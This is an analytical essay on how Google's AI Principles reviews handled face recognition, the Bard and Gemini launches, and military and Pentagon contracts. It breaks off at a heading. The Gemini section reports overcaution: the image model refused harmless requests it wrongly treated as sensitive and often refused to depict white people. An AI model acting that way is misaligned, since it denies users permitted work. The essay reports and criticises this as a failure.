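Google's decisions on face recognition are the best-documented example of AI Principles reviewers changing what the company sold. Face recognition software matches a face in a picture to a particular person. Its mistakes can do harm, especially if it misidentifies members of some groups more often than others. It can also do harm when it works perfectly, because a government or company can use it to track people. The 2018 Principles addressed both dangers by aiming to avoid unfair bias and by excluding surveillance that violates international norms.

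The victims of a false match are usually easy to identify. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

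### From a refusal to a precedent

Google wrote in its 2020 progress report that customers in several industries had asked Google Cloud for face recognition over the years, but that the company had never made it generally available. In 2018, Cloud's product reviewers considered a general-purpose face recognition API (application programming interface), which customers could have connected to their own software and used to look for almost anyone in almost any footage. The reviewers proposed not to offer it, and the ATRC, Google's executive review council, agreed.

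Kent Walker announced the decision in a December 2018 blog post about AI for social good in Asia, saying that the technology needed careful consideration to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes". According to ITPro's *Google Cloud says it won't sell general facial recognition software*, Google would wait until the technology was better and the law had dealt with concerns about privacy and data protection. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* placed Google closer to Microsoft than to Amazon on whether face recognition was ready for wide use.

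Google had not permanently ruled out selling the service. It held off until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", but did not explain what would settle them. Google wrote in 2021 that the ATRC had also advised Cloud to concentrate on narrow products. This advice became the useful part of the precedent because it showed later teams that they could win approval by choosing one use and making the others difficult.

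Google designed Face Match, a feature of the Nest Hub Max smart display, along similar lines. It recognises members of a household so that each can see their own calendar and reminders. Google left the feature off by default, let users delete their face data and kept the matching on the device after setup. The company also tested the model several times for bias by gender and skin tone. Google has not said whether the Nest team relied on the Cloud decision.

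### Celebrity recognition

Cloud's first narrow product recognised celebrities. Professional media companies wanted to search their huge archives for particular people without paying staff to tag the footage by hand.

*Google's Human Rights by Design*, by Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, describes how Google commissioned the non-profit BSR to assess the service's human rights risks during development, when Google could still change the design. BSR's published summary, *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), pointed out that nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, so a database might include children. Celebrities also face harassment on a much larger scale than most private individuals do. The risk depended on the footage too, since a mainstream film is less sensitive than news, users' own videos or security camera recordings.

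After the ATRC approved the service, Google released it on 30 October 2019. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) sets out most of the conditions below. The last column gives the likely purpose of each condition.

| Condition | Rule at release | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Established media or entertainment companies and their partners, after a manual check of the company and its planned use | Police forces or shops signing up |
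| Whose faces | Thousands of people on Google's own list, including actors and athletes who make their main living by choosing to appear on screen | Identifying private individuals |
| Additions | None by customers, even for private use | Turning the service into a general search tool |
| What footage | Professionally produced video, such as films, television shows and sport | Searching security camera recordings |
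| Opting out | Celebrities can send Google a request form | Recognising people who object |

AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Update* advertised a much broader service, which recognised hundreds of thousands of people, including prominent figures in politics and business, and which customers could start using with a single command. BSR had warned that governments might press media companies to remove footage of politically active celebrities. Google's narrower list reduces that risk but does not eliminate it, because actors and athletes also take part in politics.

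The fixed list was probably the strongest safeguard, since a customer could not get round it by lying about the purpose. The rules on footage depended more on customers' honesty. BSR noted that Google would have limited insight into how customers used the service, and recommended regular discussions with them about real uses and possible misuse. Google later wrote that the product team had adopted BSR's recommendations, but Barnes and Schwartz did not list these discussions among the safeguards. The opt-out was weaker than asking for consent, because celebrities had to know about the service before they could object.

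#### The missing error rates

Google reported "extensive fairness testing" of the celebrity service, but its 2020 account contains no error rates by skin tone or gender. BSR warned that such products might identify people of some races more accurately than others, but it did not examine the performance data, because Google reviewed it separately. Without those error rates, outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps were or how small the reviewers required them to be before approving the release.

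Independent researchers have tested a related Cloud feature, face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person. Google had published a prototype model card for it. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, compared Google's system with those of Amazon and Microsoft on photographs degraded by natural kinds of noise. They generally found more errors for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. Their results are weak evidence about the celebrity service, but they show that outsiders can measure such differences if they have access. Google sold the celebrity service only to approved media companies, which kept out some potential abusers but probably also made independent testing harder.

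### Credit, emotions and lip-reading

Google was similarly cautious with other Cloud products. Most of the detail comes from Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), for which journalists interviewed the people in charge of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM.

In September 2020 a financial services company wanted Google Cloud's help using AI to decide whom to lend to. Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. After weeks of discussion, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in October. As in Cloud's earlier product reviews, the main concern was discrimination, which a system trained on past data could repeat. The committee then adopted the pause on custom creditworthiness work.

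The size of this committee, known inside Google as Lemonaid, does not match the company's 2021 report, in which four senior executives review custom deals. Google may have changed the committee between the vote and the report. In 2020 the company described a body with "a clear quorum structure", which would be an odd rule for four people who must all agree. Or the four may have made the formal decision after a larger group discussed it.

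In 2020 the ATRC held back new services that infer people's feelings. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so such inferences could be insensitive. Reuters also reported that the council had more than a dozen members, all top executives and engineers.

The following year Cloud's other ethics committee, Iced Tea, began reviewing a service that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Google had released it in 2015, three years before the Principles. By the time Iced Tea took it up, reviewers were seeing more cases involving emotion recognition, surveillance and synthetic media, and Google was piloting guidelines for such cases based on dignity, autonomy and consent.

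The voice imitation in the Reuters article's title refers to a Microsoft product, which the company released with restrictions after more than two years of internal debate.

Google's reviewers also changed a research project on visual speech recognition, software that works out what people are saying from their lip movements. It could help people with hearing or speech difficulties, but it could also be used to follow private conversations in silent camera footage. Google wrote in December 2018 that it had modified the research to "clearly outline assistive benefits" and the model limitations that reduce the potential for misuse. That brief description suggests that the reviewers changed how the researchers presented the work, not the model. If so, the protection came from the model's weaknesses and would disappear as the technology improved.

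### How far to trust the published cases

Most of these accounts come from Google or from employees who ran the reviews. Rights activists told Reuters that company ethics committees cannot be truly independent and that competitive pressure limits what they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe preferred external oversight and thought it unrealistic to expect company committees to become transparent and independent.

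This criticism also applies to the choice of cases, because Google decides which reviews to describe. As a result, readers mostly learn about problems that reviewers caught in time. All three case studies in the 2020 report ended with safeguards and a launch or a published paper.

That year people outside Google had found a failure that is not among the case studies. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that Google's image-labelling service had labelled an object in a dark-skinned hand as a firearm, and that the company had apologised. Google said it had found such mistakes across a range of skin tones, with "no evidence of systemic bias", and had adjusted the service. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several images and agreed that the service might simply be inaccurate, though only more rigorous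 tests could settle the matter.

Google also influenced what its own researchers wrote about these technologies. The Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that Google, under a new procedure, told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as face and sentiment analysis. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

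Google (2023) says its annual reports include "tough lessons learned", which is partly true. For example, it disclosed the biases of its image model Imagen, and it wrote in 2021 that it had made its research review process more consistent and transparent after a prominent researcher left. The published cases are good evidence that reviewers could refuse or restrict a product, but poor evidence of how often they missed something, because Google has not published a full list of reviews or a random sample.

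### From a definable use to a general-purpose model

Celebrity recognition suited an AI Principles review. Reviewers could describe the intended use in a sentence and identify who might be harmed, namely the celebrities on the list and anyone mistaken for them. They could count errors because each test picture had a right answer. Google could also restrict the product enough to prevent most harmful uses.

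The other cases lacked at least one of these advantages. Credit scoring has a clear use, the people it could harm are identifiable, and a lender can compare its decisions across groups. But Cloud saw no narrower product that would avoid the problem, so it refused the work. Errors in emotion recognition are harder to count because the same expression can mean different things in different places. Lip-reading was still research, so there were no customers to vet.

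A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, has no single use for reviewers to describe, but they can still measure its errors on one task at a time. For example, Google researchers built a translation test from Wikipedia biographies of people whose gender was known. Google reported in 2022 that models that used the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated each sentence separately.

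The reviewers of Imagen had no comparable test. Little work existed on measuring social bias in generated pictures, and Google relied on small internal assessments. A request for a picture of a doctor has no single right answer, and people disagree about which mix of doctors a fair model should produce. Victims can also be harder to identify. A person who appears in a deepfake can complain, but a stereotype repeated across millions of pictures does a little harm to a whole group, whose members may never see most of the pictures.

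The best argument for reviewing a general-purpose model in the same way is that Google can still limit what it does. Google blocked photorealistic faces in Imagen, and a developer can train a chatbot to refuse to identify strangers in photographs. But these limits are less secure than the celebrity service's fixed list, which stopped customers from searching for anyone not on it, such as a neighbour. A chatbot may still be able to identify strangers, and a user may find a way round its refusal. Reviewers also have to think of a chatbot's harmful uses in advance and block each kind, whereas for the celebrity service they approved one use and excluded everything else.

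Cloud's restrictions did not cover Google Photos, a consumer product that also analyses faces. The Intercept (2024) reported that Photos was used for military surveillance of civilians in Gaza, and argued that this conflicted with Google's ban on using the product to cause serious and immediate harm.

Google's frontier evaluations do not fill this gap, because a model could become very good at identifying strangers without reaching a Critical Capability Level. That leaves it to the AI Principles reviewers, who have worked without the explicit surveillance exclusion since February 2025. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the reference to human rights that replaced the old commitment "almost meaningless".

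Google shut down celebrity recognition in its video service in September 2025. A year later it deprecated the whole service, which is due to close in September 2027, and recommended that customers move to its general-purpose Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. The notice does not mention whether the customer checks or the fixed list of faces will have any equivalent in Gemini.

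## Bard and Gemini's image generator: launches under time pressure

In March 2023 Google released Bard, its first chatbot for the general public. It had kept similar chatbots from the public for about three years, but changed course after a competitor, OpenAI, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two of Google's own reviewers tried to stop the launch. In February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini and added an image generator, but within about three weeks it had to stop the generator from making pictures of people.

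### Holding back LaMDA

LaMDA, the conversational model behind Google's early chatbots, began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. He called it Meena, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Fox Business, reports that the team wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form. Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020.

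De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer developed the system further as LaMDA and kept trying to get it to users. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build it into Google Assistant and to offer a public demonstration. Unnamed people told the Journal that executives turned them down repeatedly, at least once because the program did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Both men left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company. A Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons". He added that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

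The AI Principles only partly explain the long delay. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to express support for Hitler, and some Google employees worried about the risks of such programs. Executives had become wary after years of controversy over Google's own AI, including internal arguments about bias and accuracy. They feared that public demonstrations could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising business, which earned most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Since Google had commercial reasons to wait as well as the reviewers' objections, the delay is weak evidence of the reviewers' power.

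In 2022 Google began to relax its limits on public access to LaMDA, and it considered releasing a version at its annual conference in May. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, told the Journal that the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google. The company has dismissed his concerns as without merit. ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator* (2022) reported that in August Google opened LaMDA demonstrations to small groups of Android users in the United States through an app called AI Test Kitchen. That November, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Associated Press asked research vice president Zoubin Ghahramani about generative AI more broadly. In the interview, carried by Fortune (2023), he said he did not think it would be responsible, at that stage, for Google to let people produce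 material "en masse without any controls".

### A faster route to approval

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red". In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. The article, republished by Khaleej Times, was based on an internal slide presentation and two unnamed people.

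According to the slides, a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner. Google would also find ways for development teams to do their own reviews and "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

These changes could have different effects. A quicker review can be just as strict if the company hires more reviewers or cuts paperwork. A team that reviews its own product is less independent, however careful it is, because it also wants to launch. Recalibrating the level of acceptable risk changes the outcome of a review even if the reviewers do everything else as before. The Times wrote that the consequences were not yet clear, and those who later investigated Bard did not report whether it had gone through the Green Lane.

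The slides also set different standards for different products. For the planned chatbot search, the priorities were accurate facts, safety and getting rid of misinformation. For other products Google had "a lower bar" and would try to curb hateful, dangerous and false output rather than prevent it. There was some reason to worry about that approach, because Google's own analysis found that its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content scored below human checkers and below the figures OpenAI reported for its own tools.

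The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), which has the final say on escalated reviews, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to go over products planned for the following May, including an image generator. The Times named two of the council's members: Jeff Dean, the research chief, and Kent Walker, by then Google's chief legal officer.

### The Bard decision

Two press investigations from April 2023 describe how Google came to release Bard. The New York Times based its article, which Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, on documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents for its report, which Insurance Journal also ran as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).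 Most of the employees were unnamed, but both outlets got replies from Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team.

#### Pressure from above

After ChatGPT's release, Walker told executives on the ATRC that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. As she recalled, Walker told the council, "This is the company priority", asked for its concerns and urged everyone to get in line. He also told the executives to fast-track AI projects, though some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

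Walker had announced the review structure in 2018. If Gennai's summary is accurate, the council that would hear the hardest objections to a launch now knew in advance which answer the chief executive wanted. Her summary is second-hand, but she gave it to her team at the time, before she had any reason to defend herself in the press.

In December Gennai called a meeting of her group and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scores products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. According to Bloomberg, engineers still had to reach 100% in areas such as child safety, but Gennai advised that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness.

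Bloomberg did not explain what the percentages measured. If they were the share of test prompts that a product handled acceptably, 85% would mean roughly one failure in seven. If they were the share of required safeguards in place, the figure would be a poor guide to how often the product treated people unfairly. A pass mark below 100% is reasonable in itself, because people disagree about what perfect fairness would be. Lowering the mark to save time, which was the reason Gennai gave, is harder to defend.

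#### Warnings before the launch

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. That month an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or made serious mistakes on simple questions. When Google asked employees to test the chatbot, one found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another thought its answers about scuba diving were likely to cause serious injury or death.

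Gennai's team had already documented that chatbots could produce false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. Google's researchers had raised other risks before that. According to Communications Today, in 2020 the company blocked a paper in which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Google considered the research not rigorous enough. In January 2022 it refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee, publish a mathematical argument that the largest models carry unusual privacy and security risks. A later executive presentation included a warning about similar privacy violations.

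#### What happened to the risk evaluation

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They recommended blocking the release because they believed the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards. Gennai then changed the document. The table compares what unnamed people told the two news organisations with the replies from Gennai and Google.

| Point | Unnamed employees and people familiar with the process | Gennai and Google |
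|---|---|---|
| The recommendation to block | Gennai removed it | Reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment |
| The seriousness of the risks | She played it down | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms |
| Who made the decision | She overruled her reviewers | She escalated the analysis to senior leaders, who decided |
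| Why Google called it an experiment | Leaders thought the public might forgive an experiment's faults | Google chose a limited experiment because of the internal debates |

In the statements journalists printed, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation but argued that it did not belong in the document. The accounts of how she treated the risks conflict more directly, though they could both be true if she lengthened the list of risks and described some of them more mildly. Google could settle this by publishing both versions of the document.

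Gennai said that the senior leaders came from product, research and business, and that they approved a limited launch with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google had described the ATRC in almost the same words in 2022, so the group was probably the council or some of its members, though Gennai did not name it.

It is unclear from her account what these leaders read. If they received only the edited version, they may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. They might have approved it anyway, given Walker's earlier message, but removing the recommendation would have spared them from having to decide that they disagreed with it and from being asked later why they did.

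Fortune (2023) reported that Google released Bard on 21 March, at first only to applicants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Google had tested how the chatbot responded to potential bad actors, and it warned every user that Bard might give inaccurate or offensive information (Fortune, 2023). Such a general warning helps only a little with dangerous advice, because a diver who reads it still does not know which of Bard's answers about diving are wrong.

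Another safeguard addressed one of the reviewers' concerns more directly. Google wrote in its 2023 report that it had tested for situations where people might mistake Bard for a human, and had limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns and claims to be human. These limits might make some users less likely to become attached to Bard. Google did not say whether it took these steps before the launch.

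#### What "experiment" changed

Calling Bard an experiment lowered expectations outside the company. Gennai said it also changed the review. An ordinary AI Principles review can end in non-approval, but for an experiment, she said, reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against the release, and senior leaders decided whether the risks were acceptable.

There is a reasonable case for treating experiments differently, because a small release exposes fewer people to harm and real users find faults that internal testers miss. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nemade saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Another former employee said that Google's own engineers had previously struggled to access its most advanced models.

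This reasoning depends on the experiment staying small. AI Test Kitchen had offered a few demonstrations to small groups, but Bard was a general chatbot that Google planned from the start to offer in more countries. Google also said it would soon build generative AI into its search engine. In their replies to the press, neither Gennai nor Google mentioned a limit on users, an end date or a second review that would have restored the reviewers' power to recommend against a wider release. Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework later left a similar gap for limited previews.

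Microsoft's experience supports the reviewers' caution. The company launched its Bing chatbot about six weeks before Bard, despite concerns from its own ethicists, and soon had to limit the length of conversations because some became disturbing. In February, Pichai had reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products were not the first on the market.

### The image generator

Google added image generation to Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini, in early February 2024. The feature used Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google had declined to release in 2022, partly because of its stereotypes. By 2023 the company had become more willing to let its products generate photorealistic people. In its report that year, Google said it had weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and had agreed to offer the technology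 with strict testing, classifiers and filters.

#### How a correction for bias produced false history

Within weeks, users had posted pictures showing America's Founding Fathers as Black, a pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. The tool also often refused to make pictures of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against them. These examples come from *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), an NPR report published by Michigan Public.

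Google paused the generation of people and gave its explanation on 23 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and that it wanted the tool to work well for users worldwide. Many image datasets show mostly white people or show most doctors as men, so a model trained on them tends to repeat these patterns unless its developers intervene.

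Google's correction suited requests that leave a person's ethnicity open, but Google had not accounted for cases that "should clearly not show a range". In Raghavan's example, someone who asks for football players will probably want to see a range of people. Other users specify the person's ethnicity, as in "a white veterinarian with a dog", or name a historical setting that largely determines who should appear.

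The second fault was excessive caution. Raghavan wrote that "over time" the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and had refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He did not say whether this happened before or after the launch. If it happened after, even a thorough launch review would have missed it, and Google would have needed to keep testing the feature after release.

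Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search and from the company's underlying models. By his account, Google introduced the problem when it tuned the feature, so tests of Imagen 2 alone might not have revealed it. He did not describe the tuning technique or the tests Google ran before the launch, and he did not say whether anyone had noticed the false pictures.

Gemini's written answers also drew complaints. When a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, the chatbot replied that it was difficult to say. Google did not explain this answer, but it resembles the image generator's failure. Google's 2023 generative AI policy called for neutral answers based on authoritative, consensus facts, or for several perspectives. Offering several perspectives makes sense when a question is contested, but it is absurd when comparing the harm done by libertarians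 and Stalin.

#### What Pichai promised

On 27 February Pichai told employees in a memo, which NPR reviewed, that the responses had offended users and shown bias. He called this "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, more robust evaluations and adversarial testing, and technical recommendations. Google hoped to relaunch the image feature within weeks, and Raghavan promised extensive testing first.

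Google already claimed to do much of this. According to its 2023 report, it ran adversarial tests before major launches and reviewed all generative AI projects against its AI Principles. Pichai was in effect admitting that these checks had not been good enough. In the part of the memo NPR quoted, he did not say which check had failed, who would run the improved process or what score a product would need to pass. Google split up the Responsible Innovation team in the same year, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible for keeping his promises.

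### Missed, overruled or without a standard

A review may fail to prevent a bad launch because the reviewers miss the problem, find it but are overruled, or have no standard for judging it a problem. These failures need different remedies, since better tests won't help if executives ignore the results.

With Bard, the evidence clearly favours the second explanation. Two reviewers judged the chatbot unready and recommended blocking it. Employees outside the review team had also found dangerous answers. Gennai disputed that she alone had overruled the reviewers, but by her own account senior leaders went ahead after receiving a long list of risks. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud. That may have been a serious weakness for other products, but it cannot explain Bard's launch, because Bard was reviewed.

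A weak standard probably made it easier to overrule the reviewers. According to Gennai, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to release an experiment, and no published rule set the number of dangerous answers that would make a chatbot unfit to launch. The leaders could therefore accept the same facts as the reviewers and reach a different judgement, without having to openly waive a rule.

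There is much less evidence about the image generator. Neither Raghavan nor NPR mentioned a reviewer who had warned about false historical pictures, so there is no evidence that Google overruled one. Such a warning could still have gone unreported, since the objections to Bard became public only because employees talked to journalists.

The most likely explanation for the pictures is that Google had no standard for judging when a correction for bias had gone too far. Google had long treated too little diversity as a failure, and it tuned the feature to prevent that. Its public account of the risks of generating people discussed deepfakes and misinformation but not overcorrection. Google had also acknowledged in 2022 that methods for measuring bias in generated pictures were scarce. A tester who checked only whether the pictures showed a range of people would have missed the problem.

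Another possible explanation is that the testers missed the problem. Google's 2023 policy covered misinformation and asked for answers based on consensus facts, and a reviewer could reasonably have applied that to a picture of the Founding Fathers. A tester could have spotted the problem at once by asking for pictures of a few well-known historical figures. Google's description of adversarial testing suggests one reason why nobody did. Testers gave a model malicious or inadvertently harmful requests to see whether it broke the content policy, and a request for a picture of a pope doesn't fit either description.

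The slides, the recording and the employees' accounts document the time pressure on Bard well. For the image generator, the only evidence of time pressure is the general race between AI companies, and there is no comparable record of anyone cutting its review short.

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, about fourteen months after releasing Bard and three months after releasing the image generator. Even the current version probably wouldn't have stopped either launch. It has no Critical Capability Level for historically false images or for ordinary factual errors, even though an error such as bad diving advice could kill somebody. The reviewers' concern about emotional attachment comes closer to the framework's level for harmful manipulation, but that level also requires harm on a severe scale.

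## Military and government contracts: reviewing the customer

In a deal review, Google can study a government contract's named customer, stated purpose and written terms before it signs. Its reviewers had to guess who would use Bard and its image generator, and why, because Google offered those products to the general public. A capability test can't replace a deal review, because a model will get the same score whether the buyer is a hospital or an army.

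Suppose two ministries want the same translation model, one to answer letters from the public and the other to sort through intercepted phone calls. The model will make about as many mistakes for both, but a mistake in translating a letter delays a reply, while one in translating a phone call may put an innocent person under suspicion. A ministry's contractual promise not to translate phone calls protects people only if Google can detect a breach and then cut off the service.

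### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Biddle (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that it gives Israel's military and top weapons manufacturers advanced AI tools. Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work.

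Both descriptions could be accurate, since an arms manufacturer also runs payroll and stores email. But Google's statement describes what it intended, and a customer can use the service for something else. Someone reviewing the deal would need to know whether Google could detect a forbidden use, refuse it or suspend the service. Those questions are hard to answer for cloud computing in general, because customers bring their own data and build their own software.

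When the BBC asked about Google's military work in October 2026, a spokesperson replied that the company follows "a consistent process" for public-sector contracts, which includes compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI Principles. Financial Express printed the statement in *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The statement described how Google reviews contracts, but not what the reviewers concluded about Nimbus or which uses Google could refuse.

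Google was working on Nimbus while the 2018 Principles were in force, so their exclusions did not stop it from serving military customers. The weapons clause did not rule out general-purpose tools such as cloud computing. A reviewer could have argued that the clause covered a particular "implementation", such as a targeting system running on Google's servers, but would first have had to know that the customer was building one.

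### The February 2025 Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the Principles and removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. These had been its clearest limits on what customers could do with its AI. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report in Fortune, noted that the change came weeks after Sundar Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That timing does not establish a motive. On the same day as the change, Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which revised its rules for testing what its AI could do.

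The new text includes human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. It also refers to due diligence, the checks a company makes before and during a project. Google's 2025 progress report describes the central test as whether the likely overall benefits of the work "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

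| Subject | 2018 Principles | February 2025 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google would not pursue technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | No separate exclusion |
| Surveillance | Google would not pursue surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No separate exclusion |
| International law and human rights | Google would not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Google aims for alignment with them, through oversight and due diligence |
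| Benefits and risks | An exception for technologies likely to cause overall harm | The main test for all work |

Reviewers already weighed benefits against risks under the 2018 principles, but the exception for large benefits did not cover weapons. If reviewers decided that a technology's main purpose was to injure people, its usefulness to an army could not justify the contract. Under the 2025 test, they can count that usefulness as a benefit.

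#### Google's reasons and the objections

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new Principles in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead its development. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". When AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to this post, which did not mention those promises.

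Their argument gives Google a reason to work with democratic armies. It could also support giving up a fixed list, since such a list might have forced reviewers to refuse a defensive weapon that would save many lives. But it does not explain why Google had to remove the surveillance clause. Google could have helped democracies defend themselves while refusing surveillance that breaks international norms, unless it expected democratic customers to ask for such surveillance.

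The NYU Stern Center complains that the new reference to human rights means almost nothing. That is a little harsh, because a reviewer can still cite human rights when arguing against a contract. But the reviewer now has to persuade colleagues that the risk is too great, whereas before they only had to show that the use was on the list of prohibited uses.

The word "foreseeable" creates another difficulty with military customers, because a reviewer can foresee fewer risks the more secret a customer's plans are. A careful reviewer would treat secrecy as a risk, but the published test does not require this.

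### A bid Google dropped

Google's ethics reviewers still seem to have had some influence a year later. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. Its application succeeded, but on 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, citing records that referred to the review.

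Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing" for its withdrawal from the drone swarm contest. According to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, a spokesperson also said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced in the contest.

The records are evidence that a review took place before Google withdrew, but not that it was the reason. Companies sometimes drop bids because they are short of staff, but it is odd to discover a shortage of resources just after winning a place, and Google had entered the contest only a few weeks earlier. If the review was the reason, it came late, because Google had already submitted its proposal.

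The drone contest was also easy to review because the customer had described one use. Reviewers could imagine what would happen if a drone misinterpreted a spoken command or attacked the wrong people.

### The Pentagon agreements

Google's larger agreements with the US Department of Defense, which the government now also calls the War Department, are not limited to a single use. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), presented the award as a way to speed up the department's use of AI and cloud computing.

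A freedom of information lawsuit later made more than 400 pages of contract papers public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned applications ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four contracts also provided for the company and the military to exchange information, a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale.

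A reviewer applying the 2018 list would have had trouble with this contract because it covered prototypes for many purposes. Software for scheduling deliveries would have passed, but software for choosing targets probably would not have. Reviewers could have dealt with this by approving each prototype separately.

The next agreement made that harder. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for using generative AI across the whole department (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide API access, which lets the department connect the models to its own software (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

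On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". In the announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department said the aim was to make the US military an "AI-first fighting force".

It isn't clear how an amendment of this kind fits into Google's deal reviews. In 2021 Google Cloud's deal committee reviewed custom AI early in talks with a customer, and did not review orders for standard products. API access to an existing model sounds like a standard product, but a contract that requires Google to adapt the model's safeguards sounds like a custom one. An amendment may also come long after the early talks, when the committee did its reviews. The October statement about a "consistent process" suggests that somebody reviewed the amendment, but leaves unclear which committee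 did so and on what conditions it approved.

#### What the contract reportedly allows

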